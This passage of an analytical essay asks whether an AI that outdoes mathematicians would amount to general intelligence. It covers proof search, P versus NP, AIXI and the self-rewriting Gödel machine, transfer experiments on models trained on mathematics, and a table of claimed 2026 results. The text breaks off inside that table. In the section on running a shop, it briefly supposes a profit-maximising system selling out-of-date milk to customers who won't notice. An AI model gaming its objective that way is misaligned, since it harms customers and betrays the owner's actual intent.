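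Neither result rules out total mathematical superintelligence, because the definition covers only statements that have a proof or disproof of feasible length. If the limit is 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, a computer could in principle check every possible text, but there are about 10^1,699 of them, so the search would take too long.

But the results limit even this system. It could not settle the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms. It could add an axiom that settles it, but choosing that axiom would not be a proof, and the enlarged set of axioms would still leave other statements open. When it found no proof within the limit, it could not always tell whether a longer one existed.

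Some short statements also have proofs that are far too long for any computer to write down. Suppose a formula took the length of a statement and gave the greatest length its shortest proof could have. A computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof by searching all proofs up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every statement, so no such formula exists.

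Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, quote G. H. Hardy's remark that it is fortunate that no mechanical set of rules solves all mathematical problems, since mathematicians would otherwise have nothing to do. But a machine could fall short of solving everything and still solve far more than people can, so the lack of such rules protects mathematicians less than Hardy suggests. Arora, in *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, also questions the belief that Gödel's theorem is an insurmountable barrier.

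### From fast proofs to a general agent

The claim that solving all of mathematics would amount to AGI appears in print, but usually without an argument. Santilli, in *Automated theorem proving*, calls the general problem of proving theorems "AGI-complete" and adds only "Obviously". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will eventually surpass people at every cognitive task if it can solve problems that have resisted generations of mathematicians. This is a weaker claim, because AI might eventually surpass people at every cognitive task even if success in mathematics did not imply that it would.

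The fuller argument below is a reconstruction. Gödel, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published its parts separately and for different purposes.

It begins with the observation that a precisely stated task is already a mathematical problem. Let x be the details of the task and y a proposed answer, and suppose someone has written a program R that accepts y if it is good enough. The task is then to find a y for which R(x, y) = yes. For the delivery van, x is the table of distances, y is a route, and R adds up the distances along the route and checks that the total is at most 300 kilometres.

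Proofs can also supply programs. Under the *Curry-Howard correspondence*, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, a proposition corresponds to a type of data and a proof of it corresponds to a program that produces data of that type. The two-line Lean proof earlier, which turned "p and q" into "q and p", is also a program that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. The same idea works for more useful programs. Here is the heading of one that sorts a list of numbers:

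```
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

The part after the two slashes requires the output, ys, to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, xs. To complete the definition, an author has to supply a method for producing ys and a proof that its output always meets the requirement. A machine that could complete any such definition would be a remarkable programmer. One commenter on Hilton's essay argues on these grounds that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer.

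However, some proofs show that an object exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence, and these may contain no method for finding it. The heading also sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible order of the list would satisfy it. Someone who wants a fast program has to include speed in the requirement.

In 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could find proofs, a question now central to computer science. Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. Trying every text of that length takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Gödel asked whether φ(n) might grow only about as fast as n or n². In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson quotes Gödel's view that this would have "consequences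 of the greatest magnitude", because machines could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

A fast finder of short proofs would also solve every problem in NP. For example, if a route of at most 300 kilometres exists, the route and the sum of its distances are a short proof that it does. The reverse also holds, because formal proofs are quick to check. *The P versus NP Problem* (2010) explains that a practical method for solving an NP-complete problem would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

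One problem such a machine could solve is a form of learning. Suppose someone has m examples, each an input and its correct output, and wants a program of at most K bits that gets all of them right within a set time. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it m times, so the search for one is an NP problem. Repeating the search with smaller values of K yields the smallest program that fits.

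Small programs are worth finding because they tend to keep working on new cases. A standard theorem of learning theory covers examples drawn at random from a fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of at most K bits that fits all the examples will be wrong on at most a share ε of new cases, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) · [(K + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

For a program of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. The theorem guarantees that a program that fits the examples will work but doesn't give a quick way to find one, which the fast prover would provide.

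Aaronson takes the idea further than anyone else cited here. He writes that a fast method for NP-complete problems would let people quickly find the smallest circuits that output a table of past stock prices, the human genome or the complete works of Shakespeare. He cites Eric Baum's proposal that much of what we call insight is finding short descriptions of what we perceive. He concludes that "we would be almost like gods" if knowing something amounted to knowing its shortest efficient description. That condition matters because a short description of past prices need not predict future ones.

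The last step moves from learning to action. Hutter defined an agent called AIXI, which by construction gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains how it works. AIXI treats every computable description of its surroundings as a hypothesis and gives a description of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). It discards the descriptions that its observations contradict, then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across the rest. If only a 10-bit and a 13-bit description survive, the shorter one counts eight times as much in that average.

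No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can work out all the weights. Hutter therefore also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXI-tl keeps only the programs for which it finds a formal proof that they never overestimate their reward. At each decision, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

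Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* makes proofs even more central. It starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a formula for what counts as success, and axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own program. While the problem-solving code runs, the machine searches for a proof that some change to its own code would bring more success than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change.

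Both designs require an enormous amount of searching, and a total mathematical superintelligence would do much of it quickly. Someone could ask it for a program of at most l bits and a proof of feasible length that the program earns a reward of at least v in a stated set of environments. They could then raise v until the system could find no program with such a proof. If this worked for every set of environments that mattered, the result would be an excellent agent of bounded size, so someone could build a general intelligence by asking mathematical questions.

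### Planning routes and running a shop

The reconstructed argument works well for some tasks, such as planning delivery routes, and badly for others. Suppose a courier firm has fifty addresses, a table of the 1,225 distances between them, the capacity of each van and the hours when each customer is home, and it wants the shortest set of routes that meets every condition. A programmer can write the checking program R in an hour. If the total is between 0 and 1,024 kilometres, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the minimum to the nearest kilometre. A solver that knew nothing about vans, streets or customers could do the whole job.

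If the task is to run a small grocery shop for a year, the solver can't start until someone has written R for the shop, and it isn't obvious what R should accept. If the aim is profit, the best plan may involve selling out-of-date milk to customers who won't notice. The owner can forbid that, but will also want the shop to treat a grieving regular kindly, refuse a suspicious bulk order and close early in a snowstorm. People handle such cases without having listed them in advance. Hilton also contrasts mathematics with managing a small business, and finds AI's ability to do the latter unimpressive next to its progress in proving theorems.

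This is the *specification gap*, the difference between what someone wants and what they have managed to write down precisely. It exists within mathematics too. *The P versus NP Problem* points out that people might not understand a computer-generated proof. A fast solver could find an intelligible proof only after someone had written a program to recognise one, which the paper calls a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence. It adds that the solver would also help people write that program, by making candidate programs easy to test.

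Perhaps the machine could learn what the owner wants from examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) discusses a formal version of this problem. Given samples of situations and human behaviour, the task is to find an algorithm of at most K symbols that behaves appropriately more often than chance. Other researchers had argued that this is intractable, and that machines therefore can't become humanlike by learning from examples. *Barriers* disputes their proof. Whether or not the proof holds, a total mathematical superintelligence would make the search for a fitting algorithm much easier. But the owner would still have to supply the examples, and an algorithm would have to do more than beat chance to keep a shop in business.

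The solver also lacks facts about the world, because proofs only derive consequences from premises that someone supplies. Suppose the shop has always sold milk at £1.20 or £1.50. One program that fits the records predicts a small drop in sales at £1.80, while another predicts that regular customers will go elsewhere. The solver can determine which program is shorter, but the owner has to charge £1.80 to find out which is right. The learning theorem covers only new cases that come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't apply to a price the shop has never charged. Even where the theorem applies, collecting 70,000 examples would take about 190 years using daily totals, though much less time using individual sales.

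Extra computing power can't replace missing observations. If a safe opens for only one of 10^40 codes, the program inside it can be tiny, and anyone who saw it opened once would know the code. But someone who hasn't seen this has to keep trying codes, however good they are at mathematics. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* proves the related result that if P = NP, a learner can use an unknown circuit's answers to recover the smallest such circuit exactly. However, the proof lets the learner consult a helper that guesses which inputs to try, and no such helper is available in practice.

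AIXI is subject to the same limits. Genewein and colleagues explain that it makes the fewest possible prediction errors on average across all computable environments, but still has to explore and relies on a reward signal that someone else defines. They also note that a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, including those on economies and societies. The Gödel machine needs its facts in advance as axioms, so a wrong axiom about suppliers could lead it to a valid proof that supports a bad decision.

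### What the search costs

The number of steps that AIXI-tl needs for each decision is of the order of

t · 2^l

If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms. Any useful shopkeeping program would be far longer than 125 characters, so AIXI-tl shows that a general agent of bounded size is mathematically possible but gives no practical way to build one.

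The fast prover was supposed to avoid this difficulty. But a total mathematical superintelligence that always answered within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the proof's length would show that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it either way.

The evidence on this shifted slightly in October 2026. A standard test case is 3-SAT, which asks whether some way of setting n yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recent algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refute this, because they run in

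2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is more cautious, and describes the two papers as preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

Even if the refutations are right, they bring fast proof search hardly any closer. The new exponent grows more slowly than n, but faster than any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues therefore use a hypothesis from 1990 instead, which rules out exponents that are fixed powers of n below 1, and show that many of the known lower bounds still hold almost unchanged. For example, the hypothesis would still rule out any method that finds the shortest tour of n points on a flat map in 2^(n^0.49) steps.

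The new algorithms are also useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Anthropic's models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before an improved version would overtake the best existing methods. For general 3-SAT, the threshold is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with some 2.6 billion digits. In a more favourable case, with as many conditions as variables, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions, still far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

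These bounds concern the worst case, and ordinary cases are often much easier. Standard software easily plans routes for fifty addresses. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often need far less computation than the worst-case bounds suggest, and *The P versus NP Problem* says that fast methods might work on most inputs even if P ≠ NP. Existing AI learns without finding the smallest program that fits its data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model on internet text can be seen as a rough approximation of ideal compression that improves with scale.

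This answers part of the objection about computation, but it also weakens the case that mathematics is special. If good approximations are enough for learning, developers may be able to build AGI without a fast prover. And a machine that proves only the kinds of theorem mathematicians care about may still be unable to find the smallest program that generates a table of sales figures. The reduction requires a solver that works for *every* statement with a short proof, including statements about sales records that no mathematician would study.

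Planning may be harder still. A plan for a shop must specify what to do after each possible delivery, complaint and change in the weather, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Any proof that a good plan is good might therefore be too long to be feasible, in which case even a total mathematical superintelligence might not find a good plan.

### Whether a solver has goals

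A machine that only answers mathematical questions doesn't order stock or want the shop to succeed. Under a definition of AGI that requires a system to act, it would fail. But a programmer could add a loop around it:

1. Record the latest observations.
2. Ask the solver for the shortest program that fits all the observations so far.
3. Ask which action would earn the most reward if that program were correct.
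4. Carry out the action and start again.

This is similar to AIXI but cruder, and a competent programmer could write the loop itself in an afternoon. So the fact that a solver doesn't act is a weak objection to the claim that it *yields* AGI, though a strong one to the claim that it already is AGI. The hard parts are the reward in step 3, which raises the specification gap again, and the observations in step 1.

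The loop might also be bad at reasoning about itself. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can't represent itself as part of the world it acts in. If it ran a shop, it would have no proper way to consider that the owner might switch it off. Genewein and colleagues report recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, so this may be a defect of AIXI and not of every agent built around a solver.

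### Which sense of "AGI-complete" survives

None of this shows that solving mathematical problems *requires* AGI. A system could meet Reeves's or Hilton's standard and still be unable to deal with a supplier. Even a total mathematical superintelligence could be a program that just takes in formal statements and returns proofs. It is therefore logically possible for Reeves's market to resolve yes.

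The best case that solving all of mathematics requires AGI concerns Siegel's grade, which includes work other than proving. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true, and would be straightforward to prove, as soon as he had thought of it. The hard part, he says, was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Physics World similarly notes that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* later discusses what human mathematicians might do once machines surpass them, including at building theories and explaining mathematics to people.

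A machine that did all of this without help would have to judge what is interesting, plan for years and understand what confuses a reader. Those abilities look general, but a person can have them and still be bad at running a shop. Whether a machine could have them only within mathematics is therefore an empirical question, which can't be settled by the reduction.

The claim that mathematics yields AGI holds only for total mathematical superintelligence, and only if someone adds the loop, collects the observations and closes the specification gap. In the earlier formula A ≤ S + d, the loop adds only days to d, but the observations could add months for a shop and years for a new medicine. The time needed for the specification is the hardest to estimate. If only an AGI could write it, the claim is empty, because the solver would need an AGI to produce one. If an ordinary language model could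 write an adequate specification and correct it when the owner complained, d might be short.

The reduction sets no limit on d for the grades that people forecast, because a solver that meets them may still fail on the questions the argument depends on. For total mathematical superintelligence, the uncertainty is in S, the date when such a system first appears. If P ≠ NP, no machine can find every short proof quickly as proofs get longer, and such a system may never appear.

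## Whether mathematical skill carries over to other work

A system that falls short of total mathematical superintelligence might still lead to AGI, because learning mathematics could make it better at law, medicine or running a shop. Researchers call this *transfer*, meaning improvement at one kind of task caused by training or skill in another. If transfer is strong, the delay d between a machine outdoing every mathematician and being able to do other work will be short; if it is weak, d could be many years.

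### The case for transfer

Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an AI for *autoformalisation*, which means turning ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements that a computer can check. Ideally the system would teach itself from unlabelled texts with very little human help. Szegedy, then at Google Research, argued that it could learn general-purpose reasoning in all of mathematics and computer science. He also made the bolder claim that machines will rival humans in general reasoning within years, and that autoformalisation is the fastest way there. mechvel (2020) reproduces this claim in *Agda and machine learning*, a message on a mailing list about a proof assistant. The bolder claim depends on skill in mathematics and computer science carrying over to other kinds of reasoning.

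Machine translation of mathematics into formal statements has improved a good deal. In 2022, Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) praise "amazing progress" in 2025 but note that people still checked and corrected the translations. One difficulty they list is ensuring that the formal statement means the same as the original. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator drops "above 2", the statement becomes false, and a proof assistant will accept a disproof of it even though the actual conjecture has not been disproved.

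An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary prose over two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model, says proofs seemed a useful step towards other work because earlier reasoning models did well where there was a single number to check, while a proof, like most of what people ask an assistant to do, can be mostly right, or right but badly written. Her colleague Alex Wei was pleased that the model offered no answer to the sixth problem, since models often invent an answer when they don't have one.

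Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, mathematicians who became OpenAI researchers, gave a fuller argument on the company's podcast in April 2026. A proof can take days or years of thought, and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 500-step argument without error only about 0.7% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, that rises to about 61%. Training on long proofs therefore rewards a system for noticing its own errors, which would be valuable in almost any job.

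It is less certain that the habit carries over to other work. In OpenAI's podcast *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck says only that "we are hoping" it will generalise, and compares it with teaching mathematics to students who will never prove a theorem. Ryu settled a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method in twelve hours with ChatGPT, after failing for more than forty hours without it. His example is also limited evidence, because he caught the model's mistakes himself and steered it towards new approaches.

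Bubeck also argues that OpenAI's training methods are general, so he expects similar progress in all the sciences. This argument is easy to mistake for his first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports the two together. But general methods could succeed in biology even if learning mathematics did not make a model better at biology. That would require biological problems to train on and some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

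### Hilton's case that mathematics will run ahead

That need is central to Hilton's argument in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, which he wrote after the 2025 olympiad. Mathematics is a *verifiable domain*, a field in which a computer can easily check answers. Board games and video games are also verifiable domains, and researchers have usually built superhuman AI in such fields with relatively little effort. In four years AI went from struggling with primary-school sums to winning olympiad gold. Hilton attributes much of this progress to automatic checking, which let developers reward a model for right answers millions of times without paying anyone to mark them.

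To surpass the best humans, a system needs practice on problems that people haven't solved. Hilton thought two more things would be enough, given sufficient scale: a generator of varied problems, finely graded from easy to hard, and reliable translation from prose into formal mathematics, so that the system can't earn rewards with proofs that merely look right. He considered both within reach, and vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years.

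Most jobs offer no such checking. No program can check whether a shop manager was right to drop a supplier, and the consequences may take a year to appear. Some mistakes are also expensive or permanent. One commenter on the essay thought this might matter most, because a failed proof does no harm and a machine can try again. Hilton expects AI to improve at such work anyway, through larger models and some transfer. Where that is too slow, he expects developers to collect long and costly feedback from the real world, and building the means could take several years. He therefore finds a lag of two to five years, or more, quite plausible.

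He doubts that transfer will close the gap sooner. Specialised mathematical skill carries over poorly even in people, and machine learning systems generally transfer less well than people do. He expects that as a system moves into advanced specialities, its progress will depend increasingly on intuitions that are useful only there. For several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI could therefore be far better at mathematics than any mathematician but worse than people at most white-collar jobs, with the world economy still growing by less than 10% a year.

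As a rough check on the economic half of the forecast, Hilton extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. It then stood at around 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI's own projections had revenue growing tenfold in four years, and he assumed that the same growth would continue for another four:

0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world GDP by 2033

He considered this optimistic by ordinary standards, and took it as a reason to doubt that AI would automate more than a few per cent of the economy by then. The calculation is sensitive to both of its assumptions. Tenfold growth in four years is about 78% a year; if revenue tripled every year, it would reach 1% of GDP in a little over four years. Revenue may also understate automation. If AI companies charged a tenth of what the replaced workers had cost, revenue of 1% of GDP could correspond to automating work that had cost 10% of GDP. Hilton acknowledges that the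 companies won't capture all the value they create, but doesn't estimate what share they will capture.

### The replies to Hilton

Hilton deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and one commenter thought this omission might explain much of his forecast. A system that was cheap, fast and superhuman at everything easy to check could write a lot of research code and run small experiments. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times faster, though this would also take skill at some work that is hard to check. The commenter still found a gap of several years plausible. The objection therefore doesn't refute Hilton's forecast, but it does mean that the forecast shouldn't be read as a prediction of what will actually happen, and Hilton says much the same.

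In another reply, a commenter suspected that the olympiad systems of 2025 relied little on formal proof, and that AI had instead learned to check informal arguments, as human mathematicians mostly do. A method that can judge informal proofs at a superhuman level might also be able to judge other things that are fairly easy to check, including many software tasks. If so, verification would be less of a barrier than Hilton supposes.

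Hilton agreed about the olympiad systems but guessed that their training still relied on known answers or model solutions, which don't exist for problems humans can't solve. He expects skill at easily checked programming to stay close to skill at mathematics, and skill at vaguer tasks, which he thinks make up most of the economy, to lag. Hsu describes the olympiad model as having learned from outputs with no single right answer, which gives the commenter some support, but an olympiad proof is still much easier to judge than a year of running a shop.

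A third commenter argued that cheap mathematics might change which work people choose to formalise. Some engineers may build and test things only because hiring a mathematician for ten years would cost more. If they could go through dozens of designs a day on paper for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each, whole industries might rewrite their problems as mathematics, though the commenter couldn't name one for certain. If such industries exist, a machine that does only mathematics could have large economic effects without its skill carrying over to other work.

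### Calculation, new concepts and jaggedness

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment and writes about when AGI might arrive, divides mathematical work into two kinds. The first resembles algebra, in that the solver manipulates concepts that already exist. He expects AI to make large gains wherever there is a lot of this work, but thinks such gains provide little evidence about whether AGI is near. The second is forming new concepts and then using them to form more. He would regard a machine that did this from scratch as fairly strong evidence of general intelligence.

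Benson-Tilsen says he would be very surprised if a system given little more than the bare axioms of set theory reinvented most of the definitions that mathematicians use. A proof of a single famous theorem would surprise him less, because he can't be sure in advance how much of a problem is calculation. This makes his view hard to test on individual results, since a sceptic can always decide afterwards that a solved problem was mostly calculation. He also concedes that some new concepts may be easy to find, so even if mathematicians borrowed ideas from a machine, that would not settle the matter.

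In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes mathematical research ability as having a great many dimensions. Some mathematicians who are far more productive than he is still couldn't easily prove his theorems. AI models were better than him at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. Ability that is far above people's at some tasks and below it at others is called *jaggedness*, and Litt sees no reason to think it is unique to mathematics. Even an AI that could solve many interesting research problems might not be good at every kind that people solve.

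Litt stresses that models are weak at learning about new objects. A mathematician who meets an unfamiliar kind of space plays with examples for months and develops intuitions about it, which Litt calls making friends with it. A model could read the paper that introduced the space, but he thought developers would have to train a new model to get one that could work with the idea in that way.

Litt recorded the interview before the landmark proofs of 2026, so his account of what models could do is out of date, but his point about dimensions holds up better. He had bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would be able to regularly write papers on its own for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at about $100,000 each. He later decided that the bet was a poor test of whether AI surpasses mathematicians in general, because one strong mathematician doesn't make the others redundant.

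He also suggests that the causation may run the other way, from general ability to mathematical skill. He thinks AI can't yet do high-quality mathematical research mainly because it can't do tasks that take a person six months, which is also what prevents it from automating anything else. Once models could do software projects of that length, he wouldn't be surprised if they could also do good mathematics. In that case, excellent mathematics would be a sign of general ability that came from elsewhere.

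### What happens when researchers train models only on mathematics

Experiments can test transfer directly by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring how its performance on other tasks changes. Two training methods are common. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer.

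Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Many that were good at mathematics had not improved at other work, and those trained by imitation had often become worse at it. The models differed in many ways besides training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement from the answers alone.

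| Test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the second maintained or improved its scores on everything else in the table. Their writing shows part of the reason. When asked for a resignation email, the imitator departed from the original model's preferred wording in 158 places, compared with 14 for the second copy. The imitator's departures were often words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long calculation.

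Huan and colleagues also calculate a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. The individual scores are a better guide, because a small gain in mathematics can inflate the index. A second imitator, which learned from shorter solutions and improved much less at mathematics, got an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks, while the reinforcement model got 79.6. The second imitator's rise from 10.7% to 69.3% on one planning test also pushed its index up.

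The contrast between the two methods has since become less clear. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that such comparisons usually give reinforcement learning more data to learn from. In their experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did as well when it used the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in all, including wrong ones. It did better with the best mixture of sources, but 90% of that mixture came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the result still depended partly on that method.

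Hou and colleagues' average also hides how uneven the transfer was. The score rose from 9.2% to 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only from 40.1% to 43.6% on a test of Chinese exam questions and from 34.7% to 34.8% on GroundCocoa. MMLU-Pro questions mostly have ten options, so 9.2% is about what guessing would give. The original model probably knew more than that but often failed to give its answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

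Two experiments on another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, strengthen this suspicion. In *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training on mathematics raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, from 10.7% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 43.4% on the hardest subset of that test both before and after that study's training on mathematics. The nine-point gain in the first experiment is therefore poor evidence that mathematics taught the model any science.

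Yang and colleagues' design is still informative because they trained a separate model on each of four subjects and tested every model on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
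| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training improved the model's mathematics, but training on mathematics helped little with the rest and was the least useful of the four for science. The researchers suspect that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training, so that practice of any kind brought out ability it already had. The order of training also mattered. A model that learned science and then mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test.

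Yin and colleagues found a similar effect from training on conversation. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 competition problems, with a program checking the answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with the replies judged by a second AI model trained to predict which ones people prefer. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the mathematics-trained copy 79.8%, up from 71.6% before training. Both also rose from 58.5% to over 82% on HumanEval, a programming test. At least in mathematics, the gains came partly from better reasoning and not only from format, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% of answers.

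The chat-trained copy did much better at open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model compares two replies, it won 61.2% of comparisons, against 29.9% for the mathematics-trained copy and 4.3% for the original model. Training on mathematics therefore helped a good deal, but much less than training on chat, which fits Hilton's expectation that work without a simple check will lag. But the learned judge supplied a usable reward where no correct answer existed. If developers can build equally good judges for longer and more consequential work, the lag might be shorter than he thinks.

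Other studies find partial transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to find counterexamples doubled its score in real analysis from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field supplied only 6.7% of its training problems. This transfer is within mathematics, but it is more than Litt saw between inequalities and algebraic geometry. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that practice on artificial tasks gave models a general preference for looking at a problem's structure, which carried over to mathematics, but that models still needed practice in mathematics to do the steps reliably. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that training on mathematics makes models worse at tasks that need little reasoning, though reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation.

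The experiments with full results above used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on short questions. Larger models might transfer more of their mathematical skill to other work. At this scale, mathematics is one of several kinds of training that help with other tasks, but it is a poor substitute for training on the task itself.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

People who expect strong transfer can also point out that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people a century ago and explained it with a general factor of intelligence, *g*. *Factor analysis* looks for the smallest number of such hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between scores.

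Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in models' scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the factor's share at 75%, for 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between tests, with one component accounting for 90% of the variation. The 90% figure is based on only 19 models and five tests, two of them in mathematics, so some of the agreement is due to the choice of tests. The paper's lowest correlation, 0.42, is between a mathematics test and WinoGrande, which tests whether models can tell what pronouns refer to.

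Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". Their tests were rather similar, which probably inflated the factor, and they would expect a true AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that mathematics causes the rest. Let s stand for everything that makes one model better than another across the board, such as its size, its data and the skill of its developers. Suppose a model's scores in mathematics, M, and programming, C, depend on s and on separate influences e and u that have nothing to do with each other:

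M = 0.9s + e

C = 0.9s + u

If s, M and C each have a variance of 1, the correlation between M and C is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, almost exactly the average in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. But in these equations, M does not affect C. Both scores rise if a developer increases s by training a larger model on more data of every kind, but only M rises if the developer increases only e by adding mathematics problems. Similarly, schools with good results in chemistry often have good results in French, but extra chemistry lessons won't improve students' French.

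Actual transfer lies somewhere between what these equations assume and full transfer, since the experiments show that mathematics training changes some other scores. Factor analysis can't measure how much, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways at once. Ilić and Gignac plot their factor against the number of parameters, which is one candidate for s.

A forecaster can still use a mathematics score to predict how well a new model will do other work if its developers trained it broadly, as is usual. The prediction is much less reliable for a system trained mainly on proofs.

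## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

In 2026, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in one case for 167 years. Forecasters can now check the claim that mathematics at this level requires AGI against what the same generation of systems can do outside mathematics.

### The results and how far people have checked them

| Result | System | Checks by early December 2026 |
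|---|---|---|
| 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (September) | GPT-6 Astra | The answers match a key that experts wrote in advance |
| Breakdown of the Navier-Stokes equations under an outside force (September) | OpenAI's agents | People have checked it less thoroughly than the Riemann proof |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | An unreleased OpenAI model | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
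| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | An internal version of Claude, working with Levent Alpöge | Two Lean organisations certify both the statement and the proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (23 November) | An internal version of Claude and, separately, OpenAI | Lean accepts the proofs, but nobody has published a full human review |

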